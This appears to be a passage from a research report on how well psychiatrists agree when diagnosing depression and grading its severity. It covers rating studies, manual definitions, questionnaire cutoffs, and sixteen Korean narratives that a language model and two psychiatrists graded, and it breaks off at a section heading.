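Some researchers argue that how clinicians gather information matters more than how they define disorders. In *Intra-rater Kappa Accuracy of Prototype and ICD-10 Operational Criteria-Based Diagnoses* (Rocha Neto, Sinem and colleagues, 2022), three trainee psychiatrists in Rio de Janeiro checked their existing diagnoses of 146 patients against the formal criteria in ICD-10, the previous edition of the WHO manual. The kappa between old and new diagnoses was 0.77 overall and 0.69 for depression. Few diagnoses changed, so the researchers concluded that definitions were not the main source of disagreement between clinicians.

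The evidence for that conclusion is weak. It measures the trainees' agreement with their own diagnoses, which they may have been reluctant to overturn, as Rocha Neto and colleagues acknowledge. Clinicians who know the same facts can still apply different concepts, as the videotape audiences did.

### Shared texts and scripted patients

Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, gave written cases to 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries. Of these, 639 were psychiatrists and most of the others were trainees. Each doctor received two cases, picked at random from a set of nine, and chose a diagnosis for each from a list of 30. The researchers then merged closely related diagnoses, so that a single depressive episode and recurrent depression counted as the same answer.

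Two doctors who read the same case agreed about 55% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48 for all doctors and 0.50 for psychiatrists alone. Doctors with 15 or more years of experience did not agree significantly more than those with fewer than five.

Agreement varied widely between cases. On the depression case, 88% of the doctors chose a depressive disorder, so two doctors picked at random would agree nearly four times out of five. On one of the schizophrenia cases, 41% chose obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% chose schizophrenia. Some doctors also chose depression for cases that the researchers had written to illustrate other disorders (17% for the anxiety case and 10% for a case of schizotypal disorder, a condition related to schizophrenia). The doctors could recognize a typical depression, but they agreed less about where depression ends and another disorder begins.

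Boberg and colleagues suggest that their alpha of 0.48 is an upper limit on agreement in routine practice, because every doctor received the same facts and those facts were sufficient for a diagnosis. That is reasonable as far as information variance goes, but the doctors could not ask questions to resolve doubts, as they could with a patient. Four of the nine cases also involved schizophrenia or a related disorder, partly because earlier research had found schizophrenia difficult to diagnose, so the result does not set an upper limit on agreement about depression.

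The study also does not show how much doctors agreed on severity. Two doctors who both chose a depressive disorder would have counted as agreeing, even if one thought the patient was mildly depressed and the other thought the depression was severe.

Li and colleagues did study severity. Before their three psychiatrists graded the 77 Johns Hopkins notes, they calibrated their judgments on 70 others. They read depression-specific scoring rules for the CGI-S and scored the practice notes independently. On ten notes, at least two of them differed by two points or more on the seven-point scale, and they discussed those notes until they reached a consensus. They then graded the 77 notes independently, and weighted kappa was 0.77 to 0.78 for every pair.

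Identical scores were much less common. All three psychiatrists gave the same score to only 22 of the 77 notes. Two agreed and the third differed on another 46, and all three gave different scores on the remaining nine. Comparing the psychiatrists in pairs gives three comparisons per note, or 231 in total, and the scores matched in 112 of them (48%).

Two trained psychiatrists reading the same note gave it different scores slightly more than half the time, but the high weighted kappa means most of the differences must have been small.

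*A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher ICC, 0.99. Three senior psychiatric nurses wrote scripts for ten imaginary patients, each with an intended score on a 21-item version of the Hamilton scale. One expert played the patient while another conducted the interview and scored it without seeing the intended score. The ICC compares the interviewer's total with the script's intended total. The study does not report how closely two experts agreed when rating the same performance.

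The result shows that a skilled interviewer can recover the score a colleague has written into an actor's script. That is useful for checking whether someone knows how to use the scale. Real patients, however, have no intended score and don't describe their symptoms item by item. Even with scripts, agreement varied by item. It was perfect on eleven of the 21 items, but the ICC was only 0.64 for slowed thought and movement, which an actor has to perform convincingly and an interviewer has to notice.

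The lowest agreement figures come from a study in which psychiatrists rated chatbot replies rather than patients. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists read 360 replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. They scored eight aspects of each reply from 1 to 5, including correctness, empathy and the potential for harm. The ICC ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, even though the psychiatrists had first spent 90 minutes going over the scales together, rating practice examples and discussing their differences.

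Much of the disagreement was systematic. When rating how clear replies were about the chatbot's limits, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. A colleague gave 170 replies a 4, and the stricter psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. In an interview afterwards, the stricter psychiatrist said a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Both had read the replies correctly but disagreed about what a good one should contain.

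### Why the figures range so widely

| Study | What the raters worked from | What they decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regier and colleagues | Separate interviews | Whether major depression was present | Kappa 0.28 |
| Boberg and colleagues | The same written case | Which disorder the patient had | Alpha 0.48 |
| Li and colleagues | The same clinical note | Severity from 1 to 7 | Weighted kappa 0.77 to 0.78 |
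| Chang and colleagues | An interview with an actor | Hamilton total | ICC 0.99 with the script |
| Jafari and colleagues | The same chatbot reply | Eight aspects from 1 to 5 | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 |

These statistics are calculated differently, so the difference between two rows has no exact meaning. But the spread is too large for the formulas alone to explain. Four features of the studies help explain it: how much the material had already been interpreted, whether the raters named a disorder or graded it, whether they had trained together, and how varied the cases were.

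In some tasks, psychiatrists judge material that someone has already interpreted. The acted patients are the extreme case, because the writers started from a score and wrote a patient to fit it. The written cases in the international study also began with a diagnosis, and their writers made sure that each one met the criteria. A clinical note describes a real patient, but mostly in a colleague's professional language. If a patient says that she lies awake until four thinking about the rent, the colleague may write "insomnia, ruminating on finances" and add a view of how ill she is. Three psychiatrists who read that note can agree partly because they agree with its author, much as a clinician listening to a recording may follow the interviewer.

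Psychiatrists can disagree even when the material has been prepared for them, as they did over the schizophrenia case. But someone reading a raw narrative has to do all of that preparation alone, including deciding whether lying awake worrying about the rent is a symptom, a reasonable response to being poor, or both.

Naming a disorder and grading its severity produce different kinds of error, and the usual statistics treat those errors differently. Boberg and colleagues counted every mismatch between diagnostic groups as a full disagreement and got 0.48, whereas the weighted kappa of 0.77 for the Johns Hopkins notes gave partial credit for near misses. The two figures therefore don't show that severity is easier to judge than diagnosis. For a typical case of depression, severity may be harder. Nearly everyone in the international study could name the disorder, while three psychiatrists who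 had practised together disagreed on the exact severity of the patients at Johns Hopkins. The two psychiatrists in the Korean review also agreed far more often on who was depressed than on how severely.

In *Sources of unreliability in depression ratings*, experienced raters who had calibrated their scoring reached an ICC of 0.93 on the Hamilton scale. Experienced raters who had not calibrated reached 0.55, lower than the 0.77 for people who had never used the scale before. Each figure comes from about ten patients, so the difference between the beginners and the uncalibrated experienced raters could be partly chance. The advantage of calibration is more credible, because the calibrated raters also had significantly fewer disagreements over scoring rules. Clinicians form habits with experience, and those who trained in different places may have formed different ones.

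Calibration may therefore be an important reason for the high agreement at Johns Hopkins, but Li and colleagues do not report a kappa from before the discussion, so the size of the effect is unknown. The doctors in the international study had no joint training or instructions to work through the ICD-10 criteria systematically, so their alpha reflects how doctors normally reach a diagnosis from a written case.

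The psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies did train together, but the training had little success. A longer session might have helped, but the interviews suggest another explanation. Calibration works best when raters accept the same goal and differ over details, such as where "moderately ill" becomes "markedly ill". The chatbot raters differed over what a chatbot owes its users, and Jafari and colleagues argue that better instructions would not have resolved that disagreement. Judging the severity of depression probably falls between these two cases. Psychiatrists share manuals and scales for it, but they can still disagree about, for example, how much weight to give suffering when someone continues to function.

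**How varied the cases are.** The ICC depends on the spread of cases as well as on the raters, and *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability* gives a worked example. Suppose the variance between patients is 500, the variance between psychiatrists is 100 and the leftover variance is 500:

ICC = 500 ÷ (500 + 100 + 500) = 0.45

If the same psychiatrists assessed a much more uniform group, with a variance between patients of 100, the ICC would fall to 0.14. In a very mixed group, with a variance of 2,000, it would rise to 0.77. Their reliability would be labelled anywhere from poor to excellent across the three groups, even though they disagree by the same amount in each.

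Li and colleagues drew their notes in nearly equal numbers from inpatient wards, outpatient clinics, day programmes and consultation services to capture a range of severity. The acted patients' intended scores ranged from 2 (hardly any depression) to 27 (severe). Both designs tend to raise agreement statistics because they include a wide range of severity. The chatbot replies came from only four language models and may have been similar on several of the eight aspects, which would have lowered the ICC.

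The studies differ in all of these respects at once, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. Finding out would take an experiment that changed one feature and kept the rest the same, for instance by giving some psychiatrists an interview transcript and others the note a colleague wrote after the interview.

### The closest match to raw narratives

Of the larger studies, the one by Li and colleagues comes closest to grading depression from a narrative. Three psychiatrists read text about real patients and placed each patient on an ordered scale of severity. But the text was a colleague's account of the patient, not the patient's own words. Every patient already had a diagnosis of major depression, so the psychiatrists rarely had to decide whether there was any disorder to grade. They had also practised on 70 notes and worked from the same rules.

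Most of these differences suggest that agreement on raw narratives would be lower than 0.77, but one suggests it would be higher. The Korean study's sample, which ranged from healthy volunteers to psychiatric patients, could contain more variation than a sample of people who all have depression, and that alone would raise a weighted kappa.

The international study had far more raters, but those raters named disorders in cases written to have a correct answer. The field trials and the acted interviews involved live conversation, and the chatbot study addressed a different question. Of these studies, only the Korean review had psychiatrists grade people's own free accounts of their lives, and it was very small and used unrepresentative cases.

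A developer who wants psychiatrists to label raw narratives therefore has no good published estimate here of how much they would agree. The 0.77 comes from clinical notes, written by a colleague who met the patient, asked the questions and wrote down the answers. Applying it to raw narratives would assume that psychiatrists agree just as well without that interview. It is safer to have several psychiatrists independently grade a sample of the actual narratives, and to measure their agreement before paying anyone to label the rest.

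## Where psychiatrists draw the line between normal, mild and severe

Two psychiatrists may grade a narrative differently because one consistently grades more severely than the other across cases. This is a level difference. They may also agree about most people but disagree about this one. This is a case-specific difference, the disagreement that remains after allowing for the level difference.

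Sibony and Sunstein make the same distinction in *Noise*, an outline of the book they wrote with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Their example is two judges who sentence the same ten offenders. If one judge's average sentence is longer, they call the gap "level noise". If the judges would also rank the offenders differently, perhaps because the usually lenient one is hard on repeat offenders, they call that "pattern noise". A third kind, "occasion noise", arises because a tired or hurried judge may decide the same case differently on another day. Sibony and Sunstein think pattern noise is often the largest of the three.

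The two main kinds of disagreement need different remedies. If one psychiatrist always grades one step higher than a colleague, subtracting a step from the higher grades makes their labels match. This correction doesn't work when two psychiatrists disagree about whether a quiet man is depressed or just quiet.

### A one-grade shift

In the Korean review, psychiatrist B gave the higher grade on all eleven narratives where the two psychiatrists differed. If neither tended to grade higher, the chance of all eleven differences going the same way would be about one in a thousand. The figures that follow are new calculations from the published grades.

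Lowering each of B's grades by one step, with normal staying normal, would raise exact agreement from 5 of the 16 narratives to 12 and unweighted kappa from 0.09 to 0.62. The shift would create agreement on ten narratives, remove it on three (5, 6 and 12), and leave the psychiatrists two steps apart on narrative 15.

Those three new disagreements suggest that B is less than a full grade stricter. A more realistic explanation is that both psychiatrists see roughly the same severity but B has lower cutoffs. They would then give different grades only when a narrative falls between A's cutoff and B's. This explanation fits fifteen of the sixteen narratives, because the two sets of grades never put any two of those fifteen in opposite orders. The exception is narrative 15, which A put in the lowest grade and B in the highest. But there are only four grades, so the psychiatrists could have disagreed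 about which of two "mild" narratives was more severe without the table showing it.

In the intraclass correlation calculation, the variation between the two raters was 0.313 and the leftover variation was 0.281, so by this estimate the level difference accounts for slightly more than half of the disagreement. Narrative 15 alone accounts for more than half of the rest. The leftover variation also includes any occasion noise, because each psychiatrist graded each narrative only once.

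This analysis is post hoc, because the shift was chosen using the same grades it was meant to improve. Choosing the best shift from any fifteen narratives and applying it to the sixteenth still gives 12 matches out of 16, so the result does not depend on any one narrative. But this check can't correct for the selection of cases, and the model classified twelve of the sixteen stories as depressed. B may give painful life stories more weight than A does without being stricter on ordinary ones. In a sample full of painful stories, this would look the same as a level difference.

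The shift also helps much less with the simpler question of who is depressed, where agreement rises only from 12 narratives to 13. Lowering B's grades resolves the disagreements on narratives 13, 14 and 16, which A graded normal and B mild, but it creates new ones on 5 and 6, which both had graded mild. The shift doesn't show whose cutoffs are better either, since raising A's grades by one step, with severe as the ceiling, would also improve exact agreement, to 10 of 16.

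### How the manuals define severity

Moon and colleagues report no written rules for the four grades, so each psychiatrist presumably relied on training and habit. The diagnostic manuals would have left them plenty of room to differ. ICD-10, the previous WHO manual, grades an episode largely by counting symptoms, according to *What Does the Public Know About Varying Depression Severity?* ICD-11 shifts the emphasis to how intense the symptoms are and how much they disrupt the person's life. DSM-5 uses all three, according to the comparison in *Introducing a depression-like syndrome for translational neuropsychiatry*.

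| | ICD-10 | ICD-11 | DSM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms needed for an episode | 4 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 9 |
| Mild | 2 main symptoms and 2 others | No intense symptoms, some difficulty functioning | Few symptoms beyond the required five, minor impairment |
| Moderate | 2 main symptoms and 3 or 4 others | Several marked symptoms, considerable difficulty functioning | Anything between mild and severe |
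| Severe | 3 main symptoms and at least 4 others | Many marked symptoms or fewer intense ones, serious difficulty in most areas of life | Many symptoms beyond the required five, marked impairment |

ICD-10's third main symptom of depression is lack of energy. *Affective disorders*, a comparison of the WHO's ICD-10 and ICD-11 manuals, notes that ICD-11 no longer counts it as a main symptom because it is less specific to depression.

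Two invented patients show how the choice of manual can change a severity rating. A man has low mood, little interest in anything, fatigue and five other symptoms, but all of them are bearable and he gets through his work with some effort. His episode is severe by the ICD-10 symptom counts but could be mild under ICD-11. A woman has only five symptoms, including low mood and loss of interest but not fatigue, and they are so intense that she cannot get out of bed. Her episode is moderate by the ICD-10 counts but severe under ICD-11. A psychiatrist who learned to count symptoms and one who learned to judge impairment could therefore disagree about which patient is more severely depressed. That disagreement would be specific to these cases, and one psychiatrist being stricter overall would not fully explain it.

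Experts even disagree about what ICD-11 requires. *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11* states that the number of symptoms no longer affects severity grading, whereas *Affective disorders* states that it still counts alongside intensity and impairment. According to BMJ Best Practice, a reference guide for doctors, ICD-11 requires several symptoms to be present to a marked degree for a moderate episode. Both readings are possible because "several" refers to a quantity without setting a specific number.

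Some of this vagueness is deliberate. The designers of ICD-11 wanted to leave room for cultural differences and clinical judgment, and to avoid what *Development and innovation in the ICD-11 chapter* calls "algorithmic pseudoprecision", meaning exact counts and durations without good evidence behind them. This is sensible in a clinic, where a psychiatrist can explain a decision and revise it later. But it is a problem for a dataset, because two raters using their own judgment can put the cutoff in different places.

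Kogan, Maj and colleagues (2021), in *A global field study of the international classification of diseases (ICD-11)*, randomly assigned 1,357 clinicians to apply either the ICD-10 guidelines or the draft ICD-11 guidelines to written cases of mood disorder. The two groups diagnosed the disorders about equally well, but the ICD-11 group had difficulty applying the revised severity grades to depressive episodes, even though the cases were standardized and the guidelines were at hand. Problems of this kind led to further revisions of the draft. *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11* still describes the grading of severity as unsatisfactory in both current manuals and calls for a simple, reliable rating scale.

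### Suffering, functioning and protective factors

Someone can suffer badly and still go to work. Psychiatrists following the manuals consider both how much a person suffers and how well they function, but the manuals don't specify how to weigh one against the other. This may explain some of the gap between A and B.

The three narratives that A graded moderate and B severe (3, 8 and 11) all combine suicidal thoughts or attempts with family ties or everyday activities. The model's explanations mention pride in the speaker's children and a daughter's support in narrative 3, shopping and seeing friends in narrative 8, and travel, cooking and family in narrative 11. A psychiatrist would tend to choose "severe" if they gave most weight to suicidality and "moderate" if they gave more weight to daily functioning. The published comments don't show whether A and B reasoned this way. Narrative 12 counts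 against the idea, because its speaker also described a suicide attempt and both psychiatrists graded the narrative moderate.

Protective factors, such as family support, faith and an active social life, make depression less likely or easier to bear. Moon and colleagues list inattention to them among the model's weaknesses, and A complained that the model had missed "signs of resilience" in narrative 15. If a woman enjoys spending her weekends with friends, that is direct evidence about her interest, pleasure and functioning, so it belongs in the grade. A loving family may make her more likely to recover, but she could be just as ill today. Raters who lower a grade for both kinds of fact will grade lower than raters who count only the first, though a sentence or two in the rubric could settle which kinds to count.

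### The same patients on different scales

Questionnaires can also have different thresholds. *How Can We Use Depression Severity to Guide Treatment Selection* (Zimmerman, Martinez and colleagues, 2012) reports on 245 outpatients in Rhode Island with major depression who filled in three questionnaires, all covering the DSM-IV symptoms of depression. A clinician who had not seen the answers also rated each patient on the Hamilton scale.

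| Scale | Share of patients in the severe range |
|---|---|
| CUDOS (questionnaire) | 19% |
| Hamilton scale (clinician) | 25% |
| QIDS (questionnaire) | 53% |
| PHQ-9 | 69% |

The PHQ-9 figure includes the band its developers call moderately severe. Without that band, it falls to 39%, still twice the CUDOS figure. Of the 106 patients in the moderate range on the Hamilton scale, 82 were in the severe range on the PHQ-9 and 20 were in the severe range on the CUDOS.

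Zimmerman and colleagues blamed the cutoffs rather than how well the questionnaires measure depression, because the questionnaires' scores correlated almost equally with the Hamilton scores (0.61 or 0.62). They could find no definitive study behind the QIDS cutoffs. The QIDS developers had matched the start of the severe range to a Hamilton score of 18, although specialists in severe depression usually start it at 25. The PHQ-9's developers chose cutoffs that were easy to remember. Only the CUDOS cutoffs were based on data, which came from patients whom clinicians had also rated on the CGI-S, and its developers still relied partly on "clinical experience".

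Zimmerman and colleagues argue that two sets of PHQ-9 cutoffs can track patients' functioning equally well and still put very different numbers of people in the severe group. They therefore reject the defense of the existing cutoffs that others would have tracked functioning no better. The size of the severe group matters because treatment guidelines recommend medication more strongly for it. Similarly, a model could rank people by severity perfectly and still have many of its grades marked wrong on a benchmark because its cutoffs differ from those behind the labels.

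Zimmerman (2013) later recalibrated three self-report questionnaires. With the new cutoffs, each put between 22% and 27% of patients in the severe range, and the questionnaires agreed better on which patients were severe. This is the same kind of correction as lowering B's grades by one step, but it comes from a proper calibration study.

Recalibration does not remove every disagreement. *Symptom prevalence differences of depression as measured by BDI and PHQ scales* compared the PHQ-9 with another questionnaire, the Beck Depression Inventory, in 3,703 people, most of whom had few or no symptoms. The two questionnaires gave different severity levels for 622 people. The PHQ-9 level was higher for 419 and lower for 203. Changing the cutoffs could balance those numbers, but differences in both directions suggest that the questionnaires are also sensitive to different things in different people.

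### Illness and ordinary suffering

The boundary between normal and mild matters most for a benchmark that sorts people into "depressed" and "not depressed", and it is also where the PHQ-9's labels are easiest to misread. *Detecting Depression in Patients with Coronary Heart Disease* points out that the PHQ-9's "mild depression" band, 5 to 9, lies entirely below 10, the usual cutoff for depression. In that study, 142 heart patients fell in the mild band, but a structured interview found a depressive episode of any severity in only 33 patients in the whole sample. The Korean analysis with a cutoff of 5 still counts everyone in the band as depressed. Three of the sixteen participants, those behind narratives 1, 2 and 14, scored 5 or 6. A graded all three normal, and B graded two of them normal.

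The speaker in narrative 10 had lost her son fifteen years earlier. She called his death the most painful thing in her life and said that her chest had been "completely pierced through". Her PHQ-9 score was 2, but the model predicted 10, psychiatrist A graded her mild and psychiatrist B graded her moderate. In their published comment, the psychiatrists endorsed the model's judgment but added that distressing words are to be expected when someone talks about a dead son, and that the model seemed to give them too much weight. The interviewer had asked for a painful memory, so the grief in her answer is stronger evidence of how that memory feels than of how she is day to day.

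Psychiatrists have long argued about how to separate grief from depression. Under DSM-IV, clinicians were not supposed to diagnose major depression in the first two months after a death unless the reaction was unusually severe, for instance if the person was suicidal or could barely function. DSM-5 dropped this "bereavement exclusion" in 2013.

Supporters of the change see no reason to treat a death differently from divorce, redundancy or serious illness, which can also set off depression and which the manual never excluded. They argue that depression after a bereavement resembles other depression and responds to the same treatments, so the exclusion could keep people from help they needed. The two-month limit also implied that normal grief is over by then, and few people who have lost a child or a spouse would agree.

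Critics reply that ordinary grief involves low mood, poor sleep, loss of appetite and trouble concentrating, so a healthy mourner can easily have five symptoms. McCabe (2021) found in *Bereavement is different* that bereaved people on the whole were more likely to report symptoms consistent with a normal grief reaction. McCabe warns that as depression screening spreads in primary care, clinicians will probably misdiagnose many such people as depressed.

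DSM-5 replaced the bereavement exclusion with a note that leaves the decision to clinicians' judgment. According to the note, grief tends to come in waves and leave self-esteem intact, while depressed mood is more persistent. This guidance is reasonable for a clinician, who can ask a widow whether she still has good days, but it works poorly for somebody labelling a transcript, who cannot ask. The critics' worry is therefore more serious for text labels than for diagnosis in a clinic.

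The old exclusion would not have covered the mother anyway, because her son had died fifteen years earlier. A newer diagnosis, prolonged grief disorder, is more relevant to her. Under ICD-11 it involves persistent longing for the dead person or preoccupation with them, with symptoms such as low mood and numbness that disrupt daily life. *Are time and culture useful and necessary diagnostic requirements* explains that the reaction must last more than six months and clearly exceed the norms of the person's society, culture or religion. To judge this, a reader would need to know how Korean families mourn a son, as well as how this mother does.

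Mourners themselves may draw the line elsewhere. In a survey of 1,137 bereaved adults reported by Psychiatric News (2023), more than a third met the DSM-5 criteria for prolonged grief disorder, but most respondents considered their grief a normal response to their loss, however long it had lasted. If the mother feels the same way, her score of 2 makes sense. The PHQ-9 has no question about longing, and she may not regard the pain of remembering her son as a "problem" that bothers her. The four grades don't cover prolonged grief either. A psychiatrist who thought she had that disorder but not depression would have to choose between "normal", which sounds wrong, and "mild", which refers to depression.

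The participant in narrative 16 had little to tell. The model picked out phrases such as "there's nothing to talk about", "I don't want to meet anyone" and "come back alone". It predicted a PHQ-9 score of 15 with a confidence of 1, but the participant's score was 0. Psychiatrist A graded the participant normal, objecting that the person was reserved and had a healthy habit of dealing with stress alone, which the model had mistaken for depression. Psychiatrist B thought the loneliness suggested a mildly depressed mood.

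Under DSM-5, symptoms must be a change from how the person normally is, so lifelong solitude does not count. According to the model's explanation, the participant had lost interest in activities they once enjoyed, such as travel, which would favor B. However, none of the phrases it picked out compares the present with an earlier time. The setting also makes the text harder to interpret, because a private person may well say "I don't want to talk about anything" when a researcher asks for three minutes on a painful memory. A relative could probably say whether the participant had changed.

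Narrative 13 is mostly cheerful, with promotions, a home bought without debt, and golf, but the participant also mentions a wife's illness, a COVID-19 test and side effects from the vaccine. The model predicted 0. Psychiatrist A agreed, seeing no depressed mood. Psychiatrist B graded the narrative mild because the references to COVID-19 isolation suggested recent stress, which B thought the model had overlooked.

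Stress alone is not a depressive episode, which has to last two weeks and include several symptoms. This narrative includes the phrase "struggled for two days". On the text alone, A's grade follows the definition more closely, but the participant's PHQ-9 score was 11, the highest of the sixteen. B may have noticed a real sign of trouble, or the score may reflect something neither psychiatrist could see.

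B may also have used "mild" to mean something weaker than "this person has a mild depressive episode". On a scale of normal, mild, moderate and severe, "mild" is the only way to record that a person seems somewhat distressed. Other scales have a grade for this, such as the CUDOS band for minimal depression and the second point on the CGI-S, "borderline mentally ill". Adding such a grade would give raters one more boundary to disagree about, but they would no longer have to choose between ignoring distress and diagnosing an illness.

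### Anchors and joint training

One way to align thresholds is to describe each grade in detail. *The improved Clinical Global Impression Scale (iCGI)* (Kadouri, Corruble and Falissard, 2007) did this for the CGI-S by attaching short portraits of depressed patients to its seven points. One portrait of a borderline ill patient describes periodic tiredness, unhappiness or loss of optimism that does not affect relationships or work. A mildly ill patient is tired, struggles to take initiative and sometimes performs worse at work. A markedly ill patient cries easily, eats irregularly and sees no future. Raters compare how ill their patient seems with how ill the people in the portraits seem, rather than looking for a literal match, so everyone uses the same examples instead of their own memories of past patients.

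Before using the portraits, Kadouri and colleagues asked six psychiatrists to rank them by severity. Four gave the intended order. The other two both swapped the same borderline and mild portraits, at the bottom of the scale, even though the portraits were written to be distinct. The researchers had to reword one of that pair.

The main test used five-minute filmed interviews with thirty patients in hospital for depression, recorded in their first week and again two weeks later. The raters were eleven psychiatrists with deliberately varied backgrounds and little experience of rating scales. Three used the original CGI-S wording and four used the portraits. For the first-week films, the ICC was 0.64 with the original wording and 0.65 with the portraits. For the later films, it was 0.70 with the original wording and 0.80 with the portraits, a statistically significant improvement. Different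 psychiatrists used each version, so part of that gap could reflect differences between the raters.

The remaining four psychiatrists worked in pairs. After rating each film with the portraits, they saw their partner's score, watched the film again and gave a second rating. Kadouri and colleagues found that this second rating did not help. One pair's ratings were far apart both times. Averaging the scores of four psychiatrists who never consulted each other took the same amount of work and gave higher ICCs, 0.88 for the first week and 0.94 for the second.

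Joint training seems to do more when raters talk through their reasons. The three psychiatrists who agreed so well on the Johns Hopkins notes had used the same portraits, and Li and colleagues had them discuss their larger differences first. Raters can see from each other's scores that they disagree, but by talking they can also learn that one of them counts suicidal thoughts more heavily, or that they have different ideas of "mild".

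Portraits and a discussion would probably reduce the consistent one-step gap between A and B, since they could agree on where moderate ends and severe begins. The quiet participant in narrative 16 would be harder, because the psychiatrists could agree on every cutoff and still disagree about whether the solitude was a symptom.

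## Past symptoms and present mood

Two psychiatrists can agree that something is a symptom but disagree about whether to count it, because it may have ended years ago. A man who says he could not get out of bed was clearly unwell at some point, but his grade depends on when that was and which period the rater is grading. A rater could have any of four periods in mind, shown here with the 63-year-old widow from the invented example.

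| Time frame | Where raters use it | The widow |
|---|---|---|
| The moment of speaking | The CGI-S, as Li and colleagues interpret it | Wry about her age and her aches |
| The past two weeks | The PHQ-9 | Poor sleep and tiredness nearly every day |
| The current episode | The manuals' grades of mild, moderate and severe | None, according to her interviewer |
| The whole life | A psychiatric history | Perhaps a depressive episode in the winter after her husband died |

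The choice of time frame matters most for people who are recovering. The participant in narrative 7 of the Korean review had a diagnosis of depression and described a time when they "couldn't eat or do anything" and lost more than a tenth of their body weight. They were now in treatment and "improving a lot", but still found things "a bit difficult". Their PHQ-9 score was 1. A rater who considered only the past two weeks might well choose normal, while one who graded the whole episode, including its worst weeks, might choose severe. Psychiatrist A chose mild and psychiatrist B chose moderate. In their published comment, the psychiatrists accept the model's judgment but add that its key phrases should reflect timing.

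### A painful memory and a two-week score

The interviewers in the Korean study set no limit on how old the joyful and painful memories could be. The PHQ-9 label covers only the past two weeks, and few people's most painful memory is that recent. An older participant's text and label can therefore describe periods decades apart.

The model's instructions did not help close the gap, because they called for a PHQ-9 score without mentioning a time period. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that the narratives have a related weakness, since people might tell much the same stories a short time apart even if their mood had changed.

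Using memories is also defensible. Childhood adversity and other trauma raise the risk of depression, so an account of the past carries some information about the present. The study's results support this. At a PHQ-9 cutoff of 10, GPT-4.1, without special training for the task, reached an AUC of 0.691 from the painful memories alone, 0.578 from the joyful ones and 0.724 from both.

The same model did better on texts about the present. Moon and colleagues also tested it on recordings from 265 workers at call centers and a public agency, who described their mood and stress three times a day for two weeks. Its AUC was 0.784 on these recordings and 0.875 on the DAIC-WOZ interviews, which ask about symptoms. This ordering fits the idea that timing matters, but it is weak evidence because the workers' transcripts were more than eight times as long as the memories and the three groups of people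 were very different.

### Narrative 15: normal or severe

Psychiatrist A graded narrative 15 normal, psychiatrist B graded it severe, and the participant scored 0 on the PHQ-9. The participant spoke of having "no thoughts, no hope" and of thinking they would feel at peace if they fell from where they were. They described panic disorder and trouble breathing, and had stopped driving. They also mentioned faith, family support, medication and counseling.

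Psychiatrist A objected that the model had mistaken past symptoms for current ones and missed signs of resilience. Psychiatrist B defended the model's judgment because the participant frequently mentioned panic and depression.

The phrases the model picked out offer some support for each side. The hopelessness is in the past tense, and the thought about falling belongs to a particular moment that the phrase doesn't identify. But "haven't fully recovered" and "comes back again" sound current. The interviews took place in Korea and the published phrases are in English, so translation may have affected some of the tenses.

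A's reading fits the PHQ-9 score better, though not perfectly. A score of 0 means the participant reported no poor sleep or tiredness, which is surprising for someone who has not fully recovered from depression. Perhaps the panic was what kept coming back. The PHQ-9 has no item on panic attacks, so a person could have them every week and still score 0.

B's argument from frequency is harder to defend. This participant was asked for a painful memory, and a person whose worst memory is of being ill will mention the illness many times whether or not they have recovered. In an ordinary conversation, repeated mentions may be a sign that the person is still preoccupied with the illness. Panic is also not one of the nine symptoms of depression, so repeated references to it are weak evidence of how severe the depression is.

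The psychiatrists differ mainly over the time frame, not over what the participant said. "Severe" would fairly describe the period when the participant thought about falling, but A objects that this period is over. They may also differ over severity, since A gave weight to resilience and B's comment does not mention it. If both had graded the same fortnight, the gap would probably have been smaller than three steps.

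### Grave histories with an unclear present

In three other narratives, a serious history sits beside much weaker evidence about the present.

| Narrative | History | Evidence about the present | PHQ-9 | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Death of a child | Takes medication, "can't seem to recover", enjoys grandchildren | 4 | Mild | Moderate |
| 9 | Self-hatred, days without eating, seclusion at home | Some phrases in the present tense, none dated | 4 | Mild | Moderate |
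| 11 | Repeated suicide attempts, a hospital stay, surgery on a wrist | Travel, cooking, time with a cat, all undated | 1 | Moderate | Severe |

The speaker's present state is clearest in narrative 4. The child's death is in the past, but the speaker also says that "living like this is so difficult" and that they keep taking their medication. Both psychiatrists thought the model had overemphasized past events, but they still found the speaker depressed and attributed the low PHQ-9 score to poor awareness of mood. Because the text describes current symptoms and both psychiatrists agreed that these matter, the remaining difference between mild and moderate seems to reflect different ideas of what severity means.

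The speaker in narrative 9 described living as a *hikikomori*, a Japanese term for someone who withdraws from society and stays at home for long periods. The model labeled this "a history of severe depression" and then treated the distress as ongoing. The phrases it selected include one in the past tense, "lived a reclusive life", and one in the present, "lock my door and stay inside". People often use the present tense when they tell a vivid story about the past, so the second phrase doesn't show that the speaker still lives this way.

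In their comment on narrative 9, the psychiatrists say that the current mood is unclear. A graded it mild and B moderate, which is puzzling because the period described sounds severe and the text offers little basis for grading the present. They may have started from the severe past and lowered the grade because that period might be over, with A lowering it further. If so, they disagree about the time frame, even though their grades look like the usual one-step difference in strictness.

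The same explanation could also apply to Narrative 11, in addition to the one about suicidality and daily functioning. The speaker has largely recovered if the suicide attempts came before the cooking and travel, but if the cooking and travel came first, they show what the speaker has lost. The PHQ-9 score of 1 favors recovery, since it means the speaker reported only one symptom, on several days. But the psychiatrists again called the current mood unclear, and the published phrases don't give the order of events.

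The pattern extends beyond these narratives. The comments raise timing or the speaker's current mood for seven of the twelve narratives that the model classified as depressed (4, 7, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15). Yet both psychiatrists graded six of those seven speakers as depressed. Several comments refer to "risk factors", which suggests that the psychiatrists took a speaker's history as evidence of current depression. A past suicide attempt makes current depression more likely but doesn't show how severe it is, and a severity grade can't separate likelihood from severity. Some of B's apparent strictness across the review could therefore come from giving the past more weight.

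### Timing errors in posts, notes and interviews

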